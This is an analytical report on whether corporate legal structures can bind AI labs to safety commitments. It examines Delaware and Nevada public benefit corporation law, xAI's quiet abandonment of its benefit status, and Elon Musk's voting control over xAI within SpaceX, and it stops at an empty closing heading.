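# Corporate structure as a binding safety commitment at AI labs founded since 2023

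## What can a company's legal structure oblige it to do about safety?

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have promised to put safety ahead of profit, and some cite their legal structure as the reason to believe them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a trust whose trustees elect most of the company's directors. Three younger companies chose their own structures. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. The OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence with two partners in 2024. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in 2025.

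The promise is harder to keep when the company needs money. Donations and early sales do not cover the cost of training the largest models, so a lab has to raise billions of dollars from investors, most of whom expect a return. In late 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. The company wanted a form that would appeal more to investors, and the change was a key step toward raising billions more, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Creating a PBC. What Does That Mean?* (2025).

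Corporate law determines who makes a lab's safety decisions, who can replace that person and who can challenge the decisions in court, but it mostly doesn't dictate the decisions themselves. Suppose a lab's testers find that a finished model would help an amateur make a weapon, and fixing it will take six months while a competitor sells a similar product. Whoever is in charge must choose between a delay that loses shareholders money and a release that exposes the public to harm. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and lost the resulting power struggle within days, which is why the structures that later founders chose attract so much attention.

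### Who decides, and who can replace them

Each U.S. state writes its own corporate law. Delaware law governs the OpenAI and Anthropic companies. xAI began under Nevada law as a benefit corporation, the state's term for a public benefit corporation (PBC), but later gave up that status.

Shareholders own a corporation, but under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a board of directors manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the charter provides otherwise. The charter is the founding document that a company files with the state, and it sets out the classes of shares and the votes each class carries. The board normally appoints the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), though the company's bylaws (its internal rules) may set another method. Directors usually have one vote each, but a charter may give one director more votes than the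 others.

Holders of a majority of the voting shares can generally remove a director at any time, with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, shareholders need cause to remove one, unless the charter waives that protection. If the charter lets a class of shares elect certain directors, only the holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A founder can use this last rule to protect a safety-minded director from the other shareholders by creating a class of shares with the right to elect some of the board and placing those shares with somebody who has no stake in the profits.

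Without such an arrangement, whoever holds the votes has the final say over a risky release. A board that objects can fire a chief executive who wants to go ahead, but the shareholders can then replace the board. Investors know this and bargain for that power. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that venture capital funds backing a young company usually get board seats and preferred shares, which carry privileges such as being paid first. Investors who control the board can influence the hiring and firing of senior managers, the budget and any sale of the company.

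A safety promise in the charter is harder to drop than one on a website, which the officers who posted it can delete. The Delaware Code's subchapter *Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation; Changes in Capital and Capital Stock* requires the board to adopt a resolution proposing a charter amendment, which holders of a majority of the outstanding voting stock must then approve. Shareholders cannot start the process themselves, as the legal textbook site Open Casebook points out. A class of shares gets a separate vote if the amendment would damage its own powers or special rights. A charter may also set a higher threshold for a given change, such as 80%, and repealing that threshold then requires the same 80% vote. Founders can use this rule to make a safety commitment harder for themselves or their successors to remove.

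### What directors owe to shareholders

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and the people whose interests it serves. In an ordinary Delaware corporation, those people are the shareholders. *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026) summarises the case law as saying that directors must try to maximise the company's long-term value for the shareholders, and may consider everyone else only as a means to that end.

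Under a doctrine called the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess decisions that directors make with care and without a conflict of interest. An ordinary board could shelve a dangerous model on the ground that a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulation and lost customers, and a judge would very probably let the decision stand. Because directors who want to protect outsiders can generally do so in any corporation, some scholars consider public benefit corporation (PBC) law nearly redundant, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*. But the same deference also protects a board that studies the model's test results and releases it anyway.

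An ordinary board has much less freedom when it sells control of the company. Since the Delaware Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Revlon*, directors selling control have had to seek the best price reasonably available. A board that chose a careful buyer over a reckless one who offered more would have a weak legal defense. PBC status changes the directors' duty most clearly in this kind of sale.

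### What public benefit law adds in Delaware and Nevada

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations (PBCs) since 2013. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit, and its board must manage the company in a way that balances the shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's charter, for instance, names the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The statute doesn't rank or weight these interests, so on the face of it, a board could give safety 90% of the weight or 10% and still have struck a balance.

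Nevada's duty covers more factors and is looser in one respect. Under the Nevada Revised Statutes' *Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors must consider how a decision affects shareholders, workers, customers, the community, the environment, the company's own short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public purposes, but they need not put any of these first. The exception, which a safety-minded founder could use, is that directors lose the freedom to treat every factor alike if the company has stated an intention to prioritize a specific public benefit named in its articles (Nevada's word for the charter). Every Nevada benefit corporation must also aim at a "general public benefit", a material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole.

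The two states differ more sharply over disclosure. A Delaware PBC must give its shareholders a statement at least every two years covering the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress and its assessment of the results. The board chooses the standards, and the company doesn't have to publish the statement unless its charter or bylaws require it. In Nevada, the company must report every year and post the report on its website if it has one, though it may leave out proprietary and financial information. It must assess itself against a standard from an independent body, and its directors must state whether, in their opinion, it failed in any material respect to pursue its public purposes. Nobody has to audit the assessment. The statute describes these standards as measures of overall social and environmental performance, so they don't measure AI risk specifically.

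A duty that nobody can enforce in court depends on goodwill, so the rules on who may sue matter more than the duty's wording. Neither state lets members of the public sue to enforce it. Directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person stands to gain from the company's public benefit, and in Delaware they also owe none to people merely because the company's conduct affects them. Someone injured by an unsafe model might have an ordinary claim for the injury, but could not sue to make the board honour its balancing duty.

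In Delaware, only shareholders can sue over a company's public benefit, and only if they together hold at least 2% of its outstanding shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of shares, whichever is less. At a private lab worth $50 billion, the plaintiffs would need $1 billion worth of shares. After a listing, they would need only $2 million worth. Going public exposes a lab to market pressure, but it also extends the ability to sue from a handful of large investors to any moderately rich shareholder.

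In Nevada, a shareholder must have held at least 2% of a class of shares at the time of the conduct to bring the claim, and the threshold is no lower for listed companies. The company itself, any director, the owners of 5% of a parent company, and anyone else authorised by the articles or bylaws may also sue. A Nevada lab could therefore appoint a university or a safety institute as its enforcer, an option that Delaware's PBC statute does not offer.

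A plaintiff who wins might not gain much. A Nevada benefit corporation owes no money damages for failing to create a public benefit, although a court that finds an unjustified breach may award the plaintiff's legal costs. Delaware's rules on directors' liability and legal expenses do not treat it as bad faith or disloyalty when a director without a conflict of interest fails to balance the required interests properly, unless the charter provides otherwise. A common charter clause that frees directors from damages for mere carelessness therefore covers this failure too.

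Delaware has made it easier for a public benefit corporation (PBC) to give up that status. Before 2020, under the Delaware Code's *Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights* (2019), holders of two-thirds of the outstanding voting stock had to approve any amendment that deleted or reworded the public benefit. The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 341* (2020), which the governor signed that July, replaced this rule with the ordinary amendment procedure, which requires a board resolution and then a majority of the votes. The bill also made it easier to become a PBC. The two-thirds rule now applies only if a company writes it into its charter.

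Nevada kept the higher voting threshold and applied it more widely. Two-thirds of every class of shares must agree, and each class votes even if the articles otherwise deny it a vote. The same requirement applies to changing the wording of any specific public benefit and to selling substantially all the company's property outside the usual course of business.

### Permission without compulsion

Delaware's courts first interpreted the duties of PBC directors in a written decision on July 29, 2026. The case, *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. The law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026) sets out the facts. MPower was running out of cash, and its debt agreements required it to hold at least $17 million by the end of January 2025.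 Two existing lenders, which owned about a quarter of the common stock, offered new money on condition that they could convert their debt into shares at $2.25 each, compared with the $15.50 investors had paid in the previous round. Full conversion would give the lenders about 85% of the company, and a separate agreement let them choose seven directors, a majority of the board. A committee of three independent directors took advice, looked for better offers and approved the deal.

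Other shareholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched hard enough for a better price. Vice Chancellor Nathan Cook dismissed the claims, holding that the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price does not bind PBC directors because they must balance shareholders' returns against the other two interests. A PBC board that sells control may therefore accept a lower bid for the sake of its public benefit, which helps a lab whose directors care who will own its models.

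The committee won on a less encouraging ground, a safe harbour in Delaware's PBC statute. A balancing decision satisfies a director's fiduciary duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The court read the last phrase as a bar on corporate waste, according to Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026), in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Plaintiffs must allege facts that take a decision outside the safe harbour. Those suing MPower's committee had conceded that its members were independent and complained only about price, when they needed to allege that the directors had failed to inform themselves about all three interests.

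A shareholder who went to court over the release of a dangerous model would have to show that the directors had a conflict of interest, had not informed themselves, or had done something that no sensible person would approve. A director's shares in the lab do not by themselves count as a conflict, even though the release may raise their price. Minutes recording that the directors read and discussed the test results would probably be enough to show that they had informed themselves. If competitors were selling models with similar flaws, it would be hard to argue that no sensible person could approve the release. A shareholder who objected to a delay would have to show one of the same three things, so the law protects cautious and reckless boards almost equally if they keep good records.

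The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more for shareholders, so the decision does not establish how a judge would treat a complaint that students should have received more. The court also left open whether a stricter test, "PBC enhanced scrutiny", might apply when control changes hands. Under that test, the judge would ask whether the directors' balancing fell within a reasonable range. But the safe harbour's wording covers complaints from either side, and a shareholder with the right to sue over safety will often be one who profits from the release. MPower's history is also a warning for labs that need capital, because its lenders gained the right to choose most of its board without any change to its public benefit clause.

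### How a minority of shares can hold a majority of votes

Shareholders vote on who sits on the board and whether the company keeps its public benefit, and their voting power may not match their ownership. The Delaware Code gives each share one vote by default, but a charter may give some shares more. Every majority that corporate law requires is then a majority of votes. Founders often keep shares with extra votes, called supervoting shares, so they can raise money without losing control.

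Suppose a group owns a fraction f of all the shares, each of its shares carries w votes, and every other share carries one. The group has wf votes for every 1 − f votes that the others have, so its part of the total is

wf / (wf + 1 − f).

If a group holds a fraction f of a company's shares with w votes each, and every other share has one vote, the group has a majority of the votes when wf is greater than 1 − f, that is, when f is greater than 1 / (w + 1). With two votes a share, the group needs just over a third of the shares. For example, founders who hold 34 of 100 shares cast 68 votes against 66, or 50.7% of the total. With ten votes a share, the group needs just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9%.

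By the same arithmetic, Delaware's 2020 change reduced the share of a PBC that founders must own to end its status on their own votes. Under the old rule they needed two-thirds of the votes, which requires f to be at least 2 / (w + 2), or half the shares when each founder share has two votes (w = 2). Now they need only a little over a third of the shares, if the board they elected proposes the change. Nevada's class-by-class vote blocks this route where the supervoting shares form a class of their own, because holders of the ordinary shares vote separately and the founders' extra votes don't count in that vote.

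Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange normally require independent directors to make up most of a listed company's board and to handle executive pay and nominations. A controlled company, in which one holder or group has over half the votes for directors, may opt out of those rules, but its audit committee must still be independent. An independent director has no close ties to the company or its management, but may own shares and want their price to rise.

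### Five tests of a safety commitment

A commitment is binding if the people it restrains cannot drop it at will and someone else can enforce it. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status alone does not meet that standard in Delaware, where a majority of votes can end it and the safe harbour defeats most suits. Some labs have added special share classes, trustees, a nonprofit parent or a committee with a veto. Five tests help to judge whether such additions work, and failing one can cancel the benefit of passing the others. For example, a director's veto offers little protection if the founder can dismiss that director before the vote.

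- Power to stop a decision: some identifiable person or body must be able to halt a release or a training run, because a right to give advice leaves the last word with whoever wants to go ahead.
- Independence from profit: the people with that power must not stand to gain from the decision, because otherwise each refusal costs them money.
- Access to information: they must learn of a danger in time and without relying on the goodwill of the managers they oversee, because nobody can veto a risk that nobody has reported to them.
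- Durability against removal or amendment: neither the founder nor the investors should be able to replace these people or repeal their powers easily, because the wish to do so will be strongest when the safeguard is about to cost money.
- Enforcement by an outsider: someone who does not share in the profits must be able to go to court or to a regulator, because directors, managers and shareholders may all agree to break the promise.

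## What did xAI give up when it dropped its public benefit status?

xAI was a public benefit corporation (PBC) for about fourteen months. Elon Musk set the company up in Nevada in March 2023, and it had given up the status by May 9, 2024. Hardly anyone outside the company seems to have noticed until August 2025. In the meantime Musk's lawyers twice described xAI to a federal court as a PBC.

### A purpose taken from the statute

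A casual search of Nevada's business register in 2023 would not have shown that xAI was a public benefit corporation (PBC); a reader had to open its articles of incorporation. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from the state's online business portal, lists two documents for X.AI Corp., the company's legal name, both dated March 9, 2023: the articles and an initial list. The portal classes the company as a domestic corporation and its articles as for-profit. Both descriptions fit a PBC, because a Nevada corporation becomes one by including a statement to that effect in its articles.

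According to Fan and Nguyen, Musk said that large technology companies put profit ahead of safety, and he wanted to offer an alternative. The public benefit that xAI adopted was much vaguer. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported soon after the launch of xAI's chatbot, Grok, that the company's purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole. The clause doesn't mention artificial intelligence, and it closely follows the definition of "general public benefit" in the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, the state's benefit corporation law. Every Nevada benefit corporation has to pursue that general benefit, so the clause committed xAI to nothing beyond the legal minimum.

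xAI could have bound its board more tightly by naming a specific public benefit and promising to put it first. The statute's examples include the advancement of knowledge, which is close to xAI's declared mission of advancing "our collective understanding of the universe". A company may also name any other particular benefit to society, so xAI could have chosen the safe development of AI. The purpose The Decoder quoted left Musk free to rank safety below revenue.

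### What the company owed while it held the status

The duty to consider the interests of people other than shareholders fell on xAI's board. Fan and Nguyen list Musk as the sole director and Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, as the company's secretary. Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, advised the team but had no seat on the board. Nevada places the same duty on officers when they have discretion over a matter that may materially affect those interests, and Musk was also xAI's chief executive.

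If xAI's testers had found a dangerous flaw in a new version of Grok in early 2024, the law would have required Musk to consider the people it might hurt before deciding whether to release it. There was no second director to demand the test results or vote against him. A court would have started by presuming that he had acted in good faith and on an informed basis, because Nevada extends that presumption to directors of benefit corporations.

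The annual benefit report was a more concrete obligation. xAI had to describe how it had pursued the general public benefit, how far it had succeeded and what had hindered it. It also had to explain how it chose the standard for assessing its performance, and disclose any connection between itself and the body that wrote the standard. If Musk, as the board, thought the company had failed in its purpose, he had to describe how.

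Nevada law required xAI to assess its compliance every year against a standard set by an outsider. xAI could do the assessment itself, without an audit, although The Decoder reported that an outsider had to do it. The standard-setter must publish its criteria and their weightings, so readers could at least have checked xAI's reasoning against them. xAI's directors only had to consider the effects on everyone the company dealt with, whereas The Decoder wrote that the status committed xAI to operating in those people's best interests.

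xAI does not appear to have published a benefit report. Whether it broke the law depends partly on its accounting calendar, because the report must reach shareholders within 120 days of the end of the fiscal year, or together with any other annual report that the company sends them. If xAI's fiscal year ended on December 31, the 120 days ran out on April 29, 2024, about ten days before the known date by which the status had ended. If the year ended on March 31, xAI left before its first report was due. A company could also meet the duty to its shareholders privately, but it would still have to post the report on its website.

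### How the status ended

To drop its public benefit status, xAI had to delete the statement in its articles that made it a benefit corporation. Nevada requires a two-thirds vote of every class of shares to do this. TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* dates the change to May 9, 2024.

How many people had to agree depends on who owned xAI's shares, and xAI, a private company, did not publish a list of its owners. Fan and Nguyen searched in June 2024 and found no details of any fundraising before the Series B round, which xAI announced on May 26. If Musk held at least two-thirds of every class before then, his own votes were enough. If early backers held a separate class of preferred shares, two-thirds of that class also had to consent, however Musk voted his other shares. In either case, the decision belonged entirely to shareholders.

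xAI announced its Series B 17 days after dropping its public benefit status. Investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital and Fidelity put in $6 billion for about a quarter of the company, valuing xAI at $18 billion before the investment and $24 billion after it. Had xAI still been a benefit corporation when they received their shares, dropping the status later would have required two-thirds of the votes in their series. Holders of just over $2 billion worth of those shares could have blocked it, assuming one vote per share. By acting before the round closed, xAI avoided needing their approval. The timing doesn't establish the motive, though. Musk may have wanted freedom to act before new owners arrived, or the new owners may have preferred an ordinary corporation.

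Shareholders who objected to xAI dropping its benefit status had little recourse. When a Nevada corporation becomes a benefit corporation, a shareholder who objects can require it to buy back their shares at market value, but Chapter 78B provides no such right when the company gives up the status. An investor who had bought into xAI because of its public purpose could have voted against the amendment, but if it passed, they would have had to find a buyer or keep the shares.

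xAI also did not have to tell the public. The chapter sets out the vote needed to end the status but does not require notice to customers, regulators or the press. xAI filed the amended articles with Nevada's secretary of state, where people would find them only if they looked. Regular readers of a benefit report might have noticed when it stopped appearing, but xAI had apparently never published one.

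### Fifteen months under the old description

On November 14, 2024, six months after dropping its public benefit status, xAI joined Musk in asking a court to punish OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. *Verified First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) called xAI "a Nevada benefit corporation" on the first page and a PBC twice more in the numbered paragraphs. It also said xAI wanted AI to be developed safely and responsibly "for all stakeholders and society at large".

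Musk verified the complaint under penalty of perjury, stating that its facts were true to the best of his knowledge, information and belief. He cited his position as chief executive of X.AI Corp. as one source of that knowledge, and he was also the company's only director, so it would be surprising if nobody had told him that its legal status had changed. But the complaint was 107 pages long, and a lawyer may have copied an old description of the company without checking it, so the evidence falls well short of showing that Musk meant to mislead the court.

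Others relied on the same description after xAI had dropped the status. OpenAI (2025) called xAI a PBC in its April 2025 counterclaims against Musk, although its lawyers had good reason to look for weaknesses in his case. Fan and Nguyen's spring 2025 law review article treated xAI as a current example of a novel structure designed with safety in mind. On May 5, almost a year after xAI gave up the status, OpenAI announced that its own business would become a PBC, and Fortune (2025) named Anthropic and xAI as companies that had already chosen that form.

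Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, filed the *Second Amended Complaint* (Musk, 2025) on May 22, 2025. It repeated all three descriptions of xAI as a benefit corporation. According to a footnote, the plaintiffs were following a court order and had limited their changes to certain claims, corrections of grammar and cross-references, and the removal of dismissed claims and parties. That explains why the descriptions remained in 2025, but not why they were in the November 2024 complaint, since xAI had already changed its status when the lawyers wrote it.

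The change came to light that August through records obtained by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and biotechnology. CNBC reported the finding, and MediaPost's summary of that report, *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, said the company would no longer have the same obligations to society and the environment. By then xAI had merged with Musk's social network, X, and according to TipRanks the combined company had not restored the status.

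xAI does not appear to have explained publicly why it made the change. Musk came closest to discussing the subject in April 2026, when he testified at the trial of his suit against OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk answered that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that xAI suffered from it, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported. He could have given the same answer in 2023, since a PBC is also a for-profit company. When Savitt asked why he had never formed a nonprofit to pursue artificial general intelligence, Musk replied that he had already created OpenAI and asked why he would create another, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

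### Whether the status had restrained anything

When xAI dropped its public benefit status, its directors' duty to consider interests other than the shareholders' became, for the most part, a permission, because Nevada already allows the directors of ordinary corporations to consider those interests. Musk made the decisions both before and after the change. The difference would have been very hard to detect, because xAI had only one director and nobody else on the board could observe the deliberations. Even a successful lawsuit over the missing public benefit would have won no damages.

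The stronger claim that only Musk could have enforced the duty, and so answered only to himself, is close to true for the period before Series B. Musk controlled the company and was its only director, and xAI is not known to have used Nevada's option of appointing an outside enforcer. Some early backers may have held the 2% of a class of shares that a shareholder needs to sue, but the value of their investment depended on Musk, the man they would have been suing.

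Series B would have enlarged that group. Two percent of a $6 billion series is $120 million worth of shares, which a large venture capital fund might well invest in a single company. If xAI had kept its status, each investor with that much of the series could have sued over later breaches. A claim that Musk had given too little thought to safety would probably have failed, but it would have been much easier to prove that xAI had not posted its annual report, because the statute lists that failure as a separate ground for suing and a judge could check the website.

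These investors would still have protected the public interest imperfectly, because they had bought shares to make money. A benefit report based on a general social and environmental standard might also have contained little about dangerous models. But a published report would have given journalists, researchers and legislators something to question, and Musk would have had to put his name to an opinion on whether xAI was meeting its purpose. Outsiders had never had the right to sue, but they lost this source of information when the status ended.

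The status therefore had little power to stop a release in May 2024, and dropping it probably changed no immediate decision about Grok. The status mattered mostly because, as xAI took on outside shareholders, Chapter 78B would have given each new class of them a veto over any amendment or merger that ended it. When Musk began combining xAI with his other companies in March 2025, its investors no longer had that protection.

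## Who can restrain xAI now that it belongs to SpaceX?

Elon Musk can stop an unsafe release at xAI, but nobody else at SpaceX can stop one for long if he wants it to go ahead. xAI, which began with Musk as its only director, became part of SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX went public four months later. SpaceX has a board of eight and, as a listed company, federal disclosure duties. But Musk holds about 82% of its votes and can dismiss any of the other seven directors, and its bylaws make it very hard for other shareholders to sue.

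### Two mergers with Musk on both sides

Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. On March 28, 2025, xAI bought X's parent company entirely with shares, so X's owners became part-owners of a combined group, X.AI Holdings. SpaceX bought that group on February 2, 2026, also with shares. At the reported values of $1 trillion for SpaceX and $250 billion for xAI, xAI's shareholders would have received a fifth of the enlarged company.

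Musk was a shareholder, director and officer of both xAI and X before they merged, and he was running both SpaceX and xAI when SpaceX bought xAI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus of June 3, treats both mergers as deals between entities under common control. SpaceX restated its past accounts to include xAI and X, much as if one owner had moved assets between his own companies.

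A merger normally needs approval from the target's board and then its shareholders. Musk controlled the companies and sat on their boards. xAI's outside investors lacked the veto that public benefit status might have given them. All the companies were private, so none had to publish the merger documents that listed companies send to shareholders. The board votes do not appear to be public.

When a company deals with its own controlling shareholder, its board often asks an investment bank for a fairness opinion, a letter stating that the price is fair to the other shareholders. Neither merger appears to have a published one. Such an opinion would have protected xAI's minority investors against a bad price, but the bank would not have assessed whether the new owner would handle dangerous models carefully.

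SpaceX kept xAI as a subsidiary, a separate company whose shares it owns. A parent does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, so xAI's lenders, and anyone who won damages over something Grok had done, could ordinarily claim only xAI's assets. This protects SpaceX's rocket and satellite businesses from xAI's mistakes but also gives SpaceX less financial reason to prevent them.

The protection has a large gap. xAI's subsidiaries rent computing equipment from the investment firm Valor Equity Partners under three leases totaling about $20.2 billion, and SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries guarantees the payments. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, has sat on SpaceX's board since 2010. Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had already committed more than three-quarters of the money from its share sale, partly to repay debt held by Valor, X and xAI's investors. SpaceX's other shareholders are therefore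 paying for some of xAI's past borrowing, despite the legal boundary between the companies.

Musk served on xAI's board until SpaceX bought the company. As the sole owner, SpaceX can now choose xAI's directors, who answer to no other shareholders. xAI's outside investors now hold SpaceX shares, so an investor who had a noticeable stake in xAI has a much smaller stake in a group that also launches rockets and sells internet access. One Valor fund, VSV II XAI Holdings, has about 1.2 million of the ordinary shares, which carry one vote each.

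SpaceX has no public benefit to pursue. Under its current charter, the *Certificate of Formation*, its purpose is to engage in "any lawful act or activity" open to a for-profit corporation. SpaceX was a Delaware corporation until February 14, 2024, when it moved to Texas under its *Certificate of Conversion* (2024).

### How Musk's shares become 82% of the votes

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares, which the public can buy, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. On the prospectus's share counts, Class B makes up 43.6% of all the shares after the offering. With f = 0.436 and w = 10, the formula for supervoting shares gives

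(10 × 0.436) / (10 × 0.436 + 0.564) = 0.885.

Holders of SpaceX's Class B shares cast about 88.5% of the votes. Musk has 91.6% of those shares, which gives him 81.1% of all votes, and his Class A shares bring his total to 82.4%. SpaceX estimated that total on the assumption that it would sell only the basic number of shares in its offering. When the offering closed on June 15, the underwriters had taken all the extra shares available to them, which reduces his share of the vote to 82.3%.

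Press reports gave several other figures for Musk's voting power because they counted different shares at different times. The highest, 85.1% in investingLive (2026), is his share of the votes before the offering and includes 350 million Class B shares that he could acquire by exercising options. Counted the same way, his share after the offering would be 84.4%. Sen, Kerber and McGee, writing for Reuters in May 2026, took 83.8% from an earlier filing. The lowest figure, about 79%, comes from *SpaceX's public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (The Next Web, April 2026). It may exclude the shares Musk has not yet earned, since without them his share before the offering is roughly 79%.

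Musk can already vote about 1.3 billion Class B shares that he will keep only if SpaceX meets its targets. The largest award, one billion shares, requires SpaceX to establish a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars and reach a series of market values, the last of them $7.5 trillion. The other 302 million depend on a similar series of market values and on data centers outside Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. The unearned shares carry about a fifth of SpaceX's votes, but Musk would still have about 78% without them.

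The awards also bear on whether Musk is independent of profit. Delaying a profitable model could lower the company's market value and slow the spending on computing that he needs for the second award. More shares may not influence him much because he is already so rich, but he has the final say over xAI's safety and the most to gain from its growth.

Musk could sell most of his stake and still choose most of the board. A Class B share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, so the class shrinks with each sale. Other people hold about 477 million Class B shares. If they kept them all, Musk could hold a majority of the class with slightly more than 477 million of his own, or about 3.6% of all SpaceX shares.

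### A board that Musk can replace

Class B holders, voting by themselves, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which is five seats on a board of eight. Those seats belong to Musk, Gracias, SpaceX's president Gwynne Shotwell, the Google executive Donald Harrison and the venture capitalist Luke Nosek. All shareholders vote together on the other three, so Musk, with 82% of the vote, decides those as well.

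Musk can also remove directors without giving a reason. The charter lets holders of enough votes act without prior notice by signing a written consent instead of holding a meeting. If xAI's testers found that a new version of Grok could help people attack power stations, five directors could validly vote to hold it back. Musk could then dismiss all five the same day and appoint others who would reverse the decision.

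The directors cannot respond by dismissing Musk. Removing him as a director, chief executive or chairman requires the consent of holders of a majority of the Class B shares, and he holds over 90% of them. OpenAI's board, by contrast, had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, though it could not make the dismissal last.

These rights have no end date. Class B keeps its seats as long as one share remains, and a holder can pass shares to relatives or to certain trusts without losing the extra votes. SpaceX can issue more Class B shares only to Musk, his family and entities the charter permits. Musk's control could therefore pass to his heirs, who may have different views about AI.

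As a controlled company, SpaceX is exempt from some of Nasdaq's independence rules, but it still counts five of its eight directors as independent: Harrison, Nosek, Ira Ehrenpreis, Randy Glein and Steve Jurvetson. It uses the exemption to put Gracias, who is not independent, on the committee that handles pay and recommends new directors. Nasdaq's rules would not stop Musk from replacing the independent majority later.

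Some of the independent directors also have money or business ties at stake. Nosek holds about 33 million shares, worth almost $4.5 billion at the offering price of $135. Ehrenpreis is also a director of Musk's car company, Tesla. They may well have good judgment about safety, and Nosek sat on the board of the AI lab DeepMind before Google bought it. But a director who voted against Musk would risk a valuable business relationship as well as a board seat.

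Even a board that could resist Musk might not control his work on AI. The charter lets him own businesses that compete with SpaceX, and SpaceX gives up its claim to many business opportunities that its directors come across. If SpaceX refused to fund a new AI project, Musk could start it at Tesla or another company. SpaceX owns Grok, so he could not simply take it with him, but a safety rule that applied only to SpaceX would not cover the new project.

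### Suing the directors or forcing a vote

Directors owe most of their duties to the company itself, so a shareholder who thinks they have broken those duties usually has to sue on the company's behalf, in a derivative suit. Texas lets a listed company require plaintiffs in such suits to hold up to 3% of its shares. SpaceX chose the maximum, which was worth about $53 billion at the offering price. By contrast, a shareholder in a listed Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) needs at most $2 million worth of shares to sue over its public benefit.

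Shareholders may combine their holdings to reach the 3% needed to sue, but several very large funds would have to agree. Valor's funds hold about 3.8% of SpaceX, enough to sue by themselves. They would be suing the board on SpaceX's behalf, but Valor's founder sits on that board and SpaceX pays Valor billions of dollars in rent.

Tesla, another Musk company incorporated in Texas, had already adopted the same threshold in May 2025. According to SpaceX, a federal district court has upheld a similar rule at another Texas company, although later courts could disagree.

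A plaintiff who reached 3% would still face a difficult standard. Texas law presumes that directors acted in good faith, on an informed basis, in the company's interests and in obedience to the law. The plaintiff must rebut at least one of those presumptions and then prove a breach of duty involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. A director who skimmed a worrying test report and approved the release anyway would probably not have committed such a breach. The plaintiffs in Delaware's *Drakes Landing* case could have tried to show that the directors had not informed themselves, but in Texas proof of that alone would not be enough.

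The bylaws also control where shareholders can sue. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, explained that shareholders must first go to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes. The dispute moves to arbitration in Houston, where private arbitrators take the place of a judge, only if another court makes a final ruling that the case doesn't have to go to the Business Court. If arbitration fails too, the bylaws name a federal court in Houston and then the local state courts. Press reports, including the one by Sen and colleagues, described this as mandatory arbitration, but arbitration is the second step.

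Shareholders cannot combine similar claims in a class action at any stage, and they give up the right to a jury. The ban on class actions may matter more than the arbitration requirement, because an investor who loses $5,000 to a false statement cannot sensibly pay for a lawsuit alone, while thousands of such investors together could. Anyone who challenges an arbitration result in court must file the papers under seal as far as the law allows, so the public might never see evidence about how xAI had tested a model.

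Courts may reject some of these rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission opened the way for shareholder arbitration only in September 2025 and took no position on whether particular clauses were valid. Consumer Finance Monitor found very little case law on class-action bans that apply even outside arbitration. SpaceX also maintains that investors can agree to bring federal securities claims in a Texas state court, but it calls that position untested, and a federal statute reserves some of those claims for federal courts.

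A shareholder who did not want to sue might instead ask for a vote, for example on a proposal that xAI publish its safety tests. SpaceX describes the ownership requirement in two ways. In its warning to investors, it gives the minimum as 3% of the voting shares, again about $53 billion, but in its summary of the underlying Texas law, it gives $1 million worth of shares or 3%. Many pension funds could meet the lower figure, but hardly anyone could meet the higher one. In either case, the shareholder must hold the shares for six months before the meeting and ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for their support. Musk alone has more than 67%, so asking him would seem to satisfy that condition, but the proposal would pass only if he voted for it.

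These rules do not limit regulators or people suing over harm Grok caused them, but neither group can enforce a promise that is not in SpaceX's charter.

### The pension funds' objections and the case for Musk's control

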